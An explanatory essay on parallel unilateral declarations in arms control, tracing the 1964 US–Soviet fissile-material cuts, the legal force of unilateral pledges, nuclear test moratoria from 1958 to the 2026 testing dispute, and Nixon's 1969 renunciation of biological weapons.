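# Parallel unilateral declarations as an alternative to negotiated arms control

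## What parallel unilateral declarations are and how they differ from negotiated agreements

Arms control covers what rival states do together to make war between them less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. This is close to the definition that the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave in the early 1960s, which Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, describes as the most widely accepted. The familiar product of arms control is a treaty. Diplomats negotiate it, governments sign it, and legislatures usually have to approve it before it binds the parties under international law. Wheeler notes that the United States has also relied since 1945 on much looser arrangements, including unilateral initiatives and statements of policy.

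In parallel unilateral declarations, two or more states each announce their own restraint in separate statements, and no negotiated text binds them. Their leaders may privately agree on the timing and much of the content beforehand. Governments have used these declarations for nuclear testing and weapons material. Such declarations are also one option for the United States and China if they want to keep artificial intelligence (AI) out of biological weapons programs without negotiating a treaty. The largest example is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia announced that they would withdraw or cut mainly shorter-range nuclear weapons.

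### The announcements of April 1964

On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced in a speech that he had ordered a further cut in US production of enriched uranium, spread over four years. He said that, counting earlier reductions, plutonium output would fall by 20 percent and enriched uranium output by 40 percent (State Department, *Editorial Note*). Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are fissile materials, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged the same day to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to reduce production of uranium-235, the isotope needed for uranium weapons, but gave no figure for the uranium cut. Britain issued its own statement a day later, which included an assurance that it did not plan to use plutonium from its civil reactors in its weapons program (Hansard 1964).

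The two governments had prepared their declarations through private messages. Early in the year Johnson suggested to Khrushchev that the United States might accept inspection of plants it had closed. The Soviet reply of 2 March did not address the idea. When a US official pointed this out, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin answered that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. On 9 March Johnson proposed a joint announcement, and the Soviet government took more than five weeks to respond. By then Johnson had set a date for his speech and asked only whether he could mention Soviet action in it. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to "parallel actions" and to a Soviet statement on the same day. He reserved the decision on the size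 of the Soviet cut, saying it would depend on total production by the NATO countries. He also conceded that this was "not a disarmament measure", though he wanted to try the same method on foreign troops in the two Germanies.

Three days after the speech, Johnson (1964), in *The President's News Conference*, said that each government had acted on its own responsibility and that the announcements were not an international agreement or contract "of any sort". He called the policy "restraint by mutual example". US officials had already suggested "mutual example" in private talks in 1963 as a way to thin out forces in Germany. Around the turn of the year, Moscow and Washington had each announced a smaller military budget.

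Neither side could verify much of what the other did. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in a declassified history of the Johnson years that its staff finished in the 1970s, noted that nobody inspected the cutbacks and doubted that the Soviet Union actually stopped work on the two reactors. The United States placed one of its closed reactors under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors civil nuclear material, but the Soviet Union did not do the same. Four years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1968) told the defense secretary that US intelligence could find any Soviet plant large enough to matter but could not accurately determine the type or rate of production. They put the possible error in estimates of total Soviet output at 30 to 40 percent, so a modest cut in annual production could easily go undetected.

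Johnson described the material he was giving up as "unneeded", so the US sacrifice was small too. Still, negotiations in those years produced no agreement to stop making it. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) traces US proposals from 1956 onward for a complete, inspected halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. A 1960 US government study estimated that inspecting a single uranium enrichment plant would take nearly 370 people, and cited an estimate of 13,000 for a worldwide system. Soviet negotiators would not accept a freeze while the United States had a five-year head start, and by the end of the 1960s the Joint Chiefs had turned against the idea as well. The major nuclear powers stopped production separately in the 1990s, and as of 2010 there was still no treaty. President George H. W. Bush announced the US halt in July 1992, but US plutonium production had ended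 four years earlier, mainly for environmental reasons.

### From a lone step to a ratified treaty

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) defines a unilateral initiative as a measure that a state takes to reduce or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. It becomes a reciprocal unilateral measure when the state invites a rival to take a comparable step. If the rival responds with its own pledge, or if both states announce pledges at the same time, as in 1964, they have made parallel unilateral declarations. Other forms are closer to negotiated agreements because the two governments share a text. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) describes several of these. It was written when the US Senate and the Russian parliament were both holding up treaties, and it considers what presidents could do without the legislatures.

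| Form | Who must consent | What is written down | Who checks | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone unilateral step | The government that takes it | One state's own statement or order | Rivals, with satellites and other sensors | By a new decision, usually without notice |
| Reciprocal unilateral measures, including parallel declarations | Each government, for itself only | Separate statements, which may differ in scope | Rivals, helped by any evidence a state volunteers | By a new decision, often with the other side's conduct as the reason |
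| Joint statement or other political commitment | Both executives | One agreed text without legal force | Whoever the text names, often nobody | By disowning or ignoring the text, at a political price |
| Executive agreement | Both executives, sometimes under a statute | One text, binding in law | Whoever the text names | On the terms in the text |
| Ratified treaty | Executives and legislatures | One text, binding in law | Often inspectors, though some treaties have none | By formal notice, commonly three to six months |

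Much of the appeal of less formal arrangements is that they avoid the need for legislative consent. A US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A Russian treaty needs a majority in the State Duma and then in the Federation Council, though the Duma can override the Council's refusal with a two-thirds vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also barred US presidents from actions that "obligate" the country to cut its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a statute. The rule doesn't cover reciprocal unilateral measures, because they create no obligation. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that this is also their weakness, since either side can change its mind more easily.

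A legislature can still intervene. When the Senate approved START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, it attached a condition that if Russia did not ratify the treaty, the president would have to consult the Senate and submit a finding that cuts were in the national interest before going below the limits of the earlier START treaty. Both countries' parliaments can also use their budget powers to influence cuts.

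An agreement can provide for inspections without being legally binding. In the Stockholm accord of 1986, states in Europe and North America accepted advance notice and on-site inspections of large military maneuvers. The accord was only politically binding, meaning that governments backed it with their word and reputation. President Reagan had insisted on both that form and verification. Conversely, some treaties, such as the one on biological weapons, have no inspectors. Parallel declarations nearly always lack agreed checks because the states have not negotiated any. States then rely on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors with which one state watches another without its cooperation. A state can also offer evidence of its compliance on its own initiative, which is called demonstrative verification, as the United States did with its closed reactor in 1964.

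Separate texts let states with dissimilar forces or practices each tailor a pledge to their own circumstances, as Bidgood and Revill observe. Khrushchev could promise to stop building reactors while Johnson promised percentage cuts, and neither had to accept the other's accounting. The drawback is that the two pledges may not cover the same thing, and there is no common wording to settle a dispute. The same problem can arise after face-to-face talks if the leaders issue no joint statement. Each government may then publish its own account of the meeting, called a readout, and the two readouts sometimes differ on what anyone promised.

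### Why a rival might match a pledge

Much of the theory comes from Schelling's 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*. What each side builds depends partly on what it expects the other to build, so restraint by one can weaken the other's reason to keep building. A treaty is one way to make restraint conditional, but a state can also do so by watching its rival and resuming its own program if the rival does not hold back. For this to work, each side must understand what conduct the other expects, be able to see whether the other is reciprocating, and be able to catch up if the arrangement collapses.

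Suppose that cheating gains a state *G*, that its rival will detect the cheating with probability *p*, and that the state would then lose *L* because mutual restraint would end. A purely self-interested state keeps its pledge as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, whether or not it has signed an agreement. If detection is unlikely, however, the pledge depends on *G* being small, which in practice means that the state does not much want the weapon.

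Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that rivals who cannot negotiate freely find it easier to converge on a simple limit such as "no gas" than on "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and against whom. By that standard, the 1964 percentages were a poor choice. An outright ban would have been easier to recognize and keep to, if either side had been willing to consider one.

The psychologist Charles Osgood was more interested in distrust than in incentives. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government begins by announcing that it intends to reduce tension. It then takes a series of small steps, announcing each one in advance with a date and an invitation for the rival to reciprocate in a form of its choice. It carries out each step on schedule whether or not the rival has promised to reciprocate,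 and continues for some time if the rival does not. Outsiders should be able to confirm the steps. The steps should never endanger the state's ability to retaliate, and they should grow only as the rival responds. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists on that point and leaves the invitation open.

Osgood hoped that a run of kept promises would wear down the suspicion that each was a trick. But steps small enough to be safe may be too small to persuade anyone. A hostile government can dismiss them as propaganda, or take them as a sign of weakness and wait for more.

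Later work on signaling specifies when a pledge is informative. Suppose a state that intends to cheat would gain *B* if its rival believed its pledge, but making the pledge would cost it *C*. The pledge gives the rival useful information only if *C* is larger than *B*, because otherwise the cheat would make it too. An honest state must still find the pledge worth its cost. Words with nothing at stake have a *C* of about zero, so honest and dishonest governments can say them equally easily. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to raise the cost. A government can sink costs, for example by destroying weapons it has paid for, or it can tie its hands by making a promise so public that breaking it would hurt the government at home or abroad.

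A statement alone can be enough to coordinate two governments when both would really prefer restraint and each mainly fears that the other has misunderstood or is about to move first. It is not enough when one side would gain from being trusted and then cheating.

The US cuts of 1964 do badly on the stricter test, because a government that intended to continue the arms race could also have given up material it did not need. Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from three later cases. States that want reciprocation should choose steps that require a sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, and states that want to rebuild trust should first raise the plan privately with the rival so that it does not look like a stunt. Johnson and Khrushchev did discuss their plans privately first. The advice to choose steps that are difficult to reverse is harder to follow, because leaders choose declarations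 over treaties largely to keep the freedom to reverse them.

### When a declaration binds in law

Most unilateral pledges are political, but some create legal obligations. The leading authority is a December 1974 ruling by the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending that year, the French president and his foreign and defense ministers said publicly, on several occasions, that France would hold no more atmospheric tests after the 1974 series. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France and that there was nothing left to decide. It reasoned that a public undertaking is binding if the state making it intends to be bound, even if no other state offers a concession, accepts the undertaking or reacts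 to it. The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted narrowly, and that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider.

The restrictive reading mattered in 1995, when France prepared to resume underground testing and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the matter. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

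A 1986 ruling is at least as important for rivals who make paired statements. Mali's president had told a journalist in 1975 that his government would accept a mediation commission's line for the border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if it ran through Mali's capital. A chamber of the Court found no legal commitment in this. It reasoned that France had been speaking to the whole world and could hardly have bound itself in any other way, whereas Mali and its neighbor could have signed an ordinary agreement but had not. Two governments that choose separate statements over a signed text are in much the same position as Mali, and a court would need clear words before it treated their pledges as legally binding.

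The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gathered the rules into ten guiding principles in 2006. The main ones for arms control are these:

- A declaration can bind a state if the state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound. It may be oral or written.
- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always commit their state. Other officials can do so only within a field for which they have authority.
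- The terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt a narrow reading prevails.
- A declaration cannot impose duties on another state without that state's consent.
- A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Its own terms on revocation count, as do the degree to which others have relied on it and any fundamental change of circumstances.

Johnson's remarks of 23 April 1964 would not have qualified as legally binding, since he denied that there was a contract of any sort. But Bunn and Rhinelander warn that a court might well hold a commitment to be legally binding even if it is called political. For the United States and China, this risk is remote in practice. Neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which could hear a case only if both had consented in some other way, so a declaration's legal form would mainly affect how embarrassing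 a breach was.

### Speed, durability and reversibility

Pledges on very different weapons can be compared by their speed, durability and reversibility. Speed is the time from a government's first proposal or decision to the public statement. Durability is how long the state keeps the pledge in practice, including through changes of leader and worsening relations. Reversibility is how quickly and easily the state can undo what it pledged.

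The 1964 exchange took six weeks from Johnson's proposal of a joint announcement to the two speeches, which is very fast compared with a treaty. Doubts about the reactors make it impossible to judge how durable the exchange was on the Soviet side. A state could easily have reversed course if it had only slowed down a plant, but doing so would have taken longer if it had never built the reactor.

Durability is different from reversibility. A pledge that a president could quickly cancel may last for decades if nobody has a reason to cancel it. The US halt in fissile material production for weapons, which Bush announced unilaterally, had lasted eighteen years when Burr wrote. A treaty with a careful withdrawal clause can still fail because a party secretly violates it.

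### What the Biological Weapons Convention already bans

Any US or Chinese pledge about AI and biological weapons would add to the obligations both countries already have under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The treaty followed the US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and delivery systems designed to use them. Under Article III, the parties promise not to transfer any of these things to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organization to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the same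 activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control, including by private companies and individuals.

Whether an activity violates Article I of the BWC depends on its purpose, which is hard to observe. A laboratory may grow a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine, and this biodefense work, meant to protect against biological attack, can look much like weapons work to outsiders. The equipment is common in medicine and industry. Small stocks can multiply within days, so the quantity on hand proves little, and satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what is growing inside a building. The BWC has no inspection system. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto.

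## Nuclear test moratoria since 1958

Nuclear powers have tried moratoria on test explosions, meaning declared halts with or without an end date, three times. The first began in 1958 and lasted almost three years. The Soviet tests that ended it included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet Union observed the second alone from 1985 to 1987 because the United States refused to join. The third began in the early 1990s as separate national halts. Since 1996, none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) has openly conducted a test explosion.

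A rival can detect a nuclear test more easily than the cuts in uranium and plutonium production that Johnson and Khrushchev announced in 1964, because an explosion shakes the ground and may leak radioactive gas. Very small explosions, which are the subject of the current dispute, are much harder to detect than large ones.

### The halt of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests and appealed to the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just completed its most extensive series to date, while the United States was about to begin a large one. The halt put President Dwight Eisenhower under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, but he did not match it. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to sponsor a conference of scientists on whether a test ban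 could be monitored. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a monitoring system was technically feasible. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once treaty talks began, if the Soviet Union also refrained. Britain made a similar offer.

All three governments then hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in March, but neither of the others had followed, and it resumed at the end of September. Time magazine reported that the Soviet UN ambassador, Valerian Zorin, said testing would continue until his country reached rough parity with the United States and Britain for the year. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but he did not resume testing,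 and from then on all three states refrained from it.

The United States soon began to loosen the conditions on its pledge. In August 1958 Eisenhower had said that he would extend the suspension year by year only if an inspection system was being put in place and wider arms control was making progress. By March 1959 the United States and Britain had stopped insisting that a test ban form part of a general disarmament agreement, according to a chronology in Time. When the first year was nearly over, there was still no inspection system, but Eisenhower extended the suspension by two months. Time reported that he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which were uneasy mainly because the halt was delaying research on compact weapons with less fallout. The Soviet government responded within days that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29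 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing from the new year, but would not do so without giving notice.

By 1960, the US had promised only to give advance warning before resuming tests. The Soviet commitment depended on what "the Western powers" did, and France, which was not in the talks, exploded its first nuclear bomb that February.

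The talks had stalled over inspection. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes much of the Soviet resistance to a fear that inspectors would discover how far Moscow had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, recalled in a *Statement by the Prime Minister* that Khrushchev had told him in October 1960 that the suspension of tests was becoming less important. President John F. Kennedy, who opposed testing, sent his negotiators back to Geneva in March 1961 with new concessions. On 10 July, according to the physicist Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet Union announced on 31 August, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall,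 that it would resume testing, and it tested the next day. Its series included a bomb of about 50 megatons on 30 October.

On 5 September, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and the first US test came two weeks after the first Soviet one, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes. The United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

Whether the Soviet Union broke a promise is debatable, since France had tested four times by then and Eisenhower had declared twenty months earlier that the United States was free to test. American officials were angrier about the preparations. A series of that size takes months to organize, so the Soviet Union had been preparing while its diplomats were still in Geneva. A moratorium on testing does not stop a state from preparing to test, and a state that prepares in secret gains a head start. That head start is a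 problem for Schelling's idea that each side can rely on its ability to catch up if restraint collapses.

During the moratorium, Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, secretly carried out about 35 underground experiments in which nuclear material briefly fissioned. Each released less nuclear energy than half a pound of high explosive would. The US government did not regard these as nuclear tests, but the 1958 declarations contained no definition that settled whether they were.

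Fallout from the new tests added to public pressure for a treaty. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions without inspectors. They did not ban underground tests, which all three continued.

### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and on 10 June he wrote to President Ronald Reagan proposing that both countries stop all nuclear tests as soon as possible. On 28 July, without waiting for an agreement, he declared a Soviet halt from 6 August to 1 January 1986, and "even longer" if the United States also refrained. Bidgood and Revill count renewals in January, May and August 1986 and January 1987, though some historians leave out the one in May. The halt lasted nearly 19 months, until the Soviet Union ended it in February 1987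 after the first US test of that year. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt.

Reagan's officials dismissed the offer partly because of what had happened in 1961. Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs on Reagan's staff and was later ambassador in Moscow, wrote that many in the administration were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without verification.

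US officials also thought that a halt would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. The United States was in the middle of a modernization program that Reagan had announced in 1981, which included a revived B-1 bomber, the new MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The comparable Soviet effort had begun in the late 1970s and had slowed considerably. Some US policymakers also believed that the Soviet Union had conducted unusually many tests just before the moratorium took effect. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. Some officials suspected that the moratorium was really aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. A 1986 Soviet paper lends this some support, since it discussed how limits on testing could constrain US work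 on directed-energy weapons.

The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium also counted against him. His private letter reached Washington on 28 July, and the Soviet news agency and television carried the news the next day. Matlock later called this typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected". Reagan's staff did much the same when they rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, which a White House spokesman read to reporters just before Gorbachev's public statement. Reagan's officials had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, and the Soviet news agency called the invitation a distraction.

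A more basic objection was that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, as Reagan concluded in December 1985. He would probably have rejected the Soviet offer even if it had been announced less clumsily.

Gorbachev's halt may still have led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each brought the other's scientists to its test site to measure the yield of an underground explosion. The experiment helped rescue the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes that treaty as stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Both countries ratified it in 1990.

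The best evidence for a connection is the sequence of contacts during the moratorium. In July 1986 US and Soviet experts began a series of six meetings in Geneva on nuclear testing. The same month, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This early case of demonstrative verification would have been much less likely if the site had been in use. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Soviet persistence despite US refusal began to break down Western distrust, as GRIT would predict.

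The evidence does not show, however, that the Joint Verification Experiment depended on the Soviet moratorium. The experiment and the visits to test sites took place only after the moratorium had ended. At the United Nations in September 1984, almost a year before Gorbachev's announcement, Reagan had proposed that the two countries exchange visits. His administration already wanted better verification for the 1974 treaty, and relations had been improving since late 1984. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, two other scholars in the same review, found that the moratorium improved the Soviet image with the American public and US allies, but with only a few Reagan officials. The halt probably kept testing on the agenda and made Soviet offers of access more believable.

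### Separate halts in the 1990s

The moratoria still in effect began without a joint announcement. On 5 October 1991, in his reply to President Bush's nuclear weapons cuts, Gorbachev declared a one-year halt to Soviet tests, which Russia later extended. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. The US Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that Bush signed, with objections, in October 1992. Britain had tested in Nevada since the early 1960s, so the US law stopped British tests as well.

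In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the US halt on the understanding that other countries would also refrain from testing. China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible resumption but did not test, and in 1995 he extended the moratorium until a test ban treaty entered into force. As in 1959, a US president did not enforce a condition of the halt. This time the halt survived, partly because the Cold War was over and partly because US laboratories had begun to replace explosive tests with computer simulation and other experiments.

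The conference negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began work in January 1994. *30 years later* (Hall 2026) recounts that the talks came under strain when France and China announced that they needed some final tests. France broke its moratorium with six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996. China declared a halt to its testing on 30 July 1996, the day after its last announced test. The conference required consensus and could not reach it, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it in September by 158 votes to 3.

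Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. All 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it would match the US position. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (September 2026) reported that a 179th country had recently ratified the treaty. India and Pakistan, which have not signed, tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

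The voluntary halts have therefore continued despite the failure of the treaty meant to replace them. But they are not a clean example of restraint by declaration alone, because the five recognized nuclear powers have all signed the treaty. Under international law, signing gives a state some duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies. The treaty also gave them a worldwide monitoring network, which no government had in 1958 or 1985.

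### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System provisionally, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In February 2026 it had 307 certified facilities in operation out of a planned 337, according to a statement by the CTBTO (2026). They use four technologies:

- Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground.
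- Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The system can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere, which is roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Another CTBTO statement that month noted that the system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Sensitivity is much better near old test sites, where scientists can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by two experts at a US weapons laboratory, who thought that this method might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

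A state can try to hide a nuclear test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock wave. The US National Academies of Sciences reported in 2012 that the largest recorded reduction in the signal was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and that 20 to 40 was more realistic in hard rock, like that at China's test site. At those lower factors, a 300-ton explosion would look from a distance like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The cheating state cannot be sure in advance how much the cavity will muffle the signal.

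Such small tests have some military value. Liang summarizes the academies' view that explosions below 100 tons would help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, while those between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a state improve or validate more compact weapons. In the inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, the probability of detection *p* is close to one for a full-scale test, and the gain *G* is modest for a tiny one. The inequality is least likely to hold between these extremes, because a state could learn something useful from a muffled test of a few hundred tons that might leave only an ambiguous signal.

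The treaty provides for on-site inspections at short notice in such cases, but they can begin only once it is in force. Today, a government that suspects a rival of testing therefore has no agreed way to check.

### The dispute over resuming tests

At the end of October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had instructed the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear, and some listeners expected underground explosions while others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. A few days after Trump's statement, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests would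 not involve nuclear explosions.

Russia responded within a week. On 5 November President Vladimir Putin told his ministries and intelligence services to submit proposals on possibly beginning preparations for tests, though he repeated that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first (Associated Press, *Putin tells officials to submit plans for possibly resuming nuclear tests*, 2025). His defense minister, Andrei Belousov, went further and recommended immediate preparations for full-scale tests at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya, according to ArcticToday's *Belousov*. An ambiguous statement was enough to start planning on the other side, even though neither government had announced an explosion.

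Trump had also accused Russia and China of testing in secret. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Earlier US reports had raised concerns about the site, Lop Nur in western China, without directly accusing China of a violation. DiNanno also said that Russia had broken its moratorium with "super critical" tests, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In these tests the nuclear chain reaction sustains itself and grows, however briefly. The five powers all understand the treaty to forbid such tests, but they permit themselves subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out.

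The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first replied that the network had detected no event that day consistent with a nuclear weapon test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart in the area, both far below 500 tons, and that their cause could not be determined from these data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports both statements. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that one signal had features that fit an explosion but could also come from an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. In October the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, said that the charge still lacked independent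 confirmation.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for US testing. Its ambassador in Vienna relied on Floyd's first statement (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The Chinese government also urged the United States to renew the five powers' commitment to a moratorium. Russia also denies the charge against it. The seismic evidence does not settle who is right about June 2020. The United States may have intelligence from other sources, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

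In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognize decoupled tests. It presented this non-nuclear experiment as a way to keep rivals from hiding their explosions (NNSA, 2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in September that the administration had taken no active steps toward explosive testing that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

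The positions of the five powers in late 2026 were as follows.

| State | Last announced test | Test ban treaty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified | No explosive tests, but the president's instruction stands |
| Russia | October 1990, as the Soviet Union | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Says it keeps its moratorium and will test only if the United States does first |
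| China | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified | Denies testing and asks all five to reaffirm their moratoria |
| Britain | November 1991 | Ratified in 1998 | Keeps its moratorium |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified in 1998 | Keeps its moratorium |

Russia's foreign ministry restated its commitment on 24 September 2026 but called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the state outlet RT's *Захарова* (2026).

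The United States has a strong selfish reason not to resume testing first. It carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, while China has announced only 45. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) said that other countries would follow a US test and use the opportunity to catch up in knowledge. In 2017 the Energy Department estimated that it would need six to ten months to prepare a simple test and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. That delay gives Congress and foreign governments a chance to object, which they did not have when Khrushchev resumed testing in 1961 with a day's notice.

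Some proposals would address the suspicion about small tests without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors to confirm that there was no self-sustaining chain reaction. Independent experts had recommended confidence-building measures at the test sites as early as 2005, but some governments called the idea premature. In October 2026 Kimball was still urging the nuclear powers to take it up.

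## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet response

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not any other country did the same. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) alongside the Soviet Union. But by then Soviet leaders had decided to enlarge a secret biological weapons program, which ran until at least 1992. The decisive evidence about the program came from people who had worked in it.

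### What Nixon renounced

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced the use of biological weapons "that either kill or incapacitate". He said that the United States would limit its future biological work to defense, such as immunization, and that he had asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing stocks. The United States also promised not to use chemical weapons first, but it kept them to deter or answer a chemical attack.

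*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a secret order issued the same day and since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, contained an exception that Nixon left out of his speech. It allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that the United States needed to understand to defend itself. A serious defense program could hardly do without such research, but the research can arouse suspicion. In 2001 the New York Times reported on US biodefense projects that came close to the limits of the BWC. According to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), diplomats said that the United States had not mentioned the work in its annual declarations to other members.

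The November announcement also left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but they are not alive, and chemists can synthesize some of them, so the US Army could have classed them as chemical weapons and kept them. On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to all toxins, however they were made. If the United States had promised to give up germ weapons but kept making poisons from the same organisms, other governments would have had good reason to doubt the promise.

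### Why the United States could afford to act alone

The decision began in April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, with concerns about the state of the chemical and biological programs and how the public saw them. On 28 May, Kissinger ordered an interagency review, the first in more than 15 years according to the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). The National Security Council discussed the results on 18 November, and Nixon announced the decision a week later. Bidgood and Revill found no sign that the US government had discussed the plan with Moscow beforehand.

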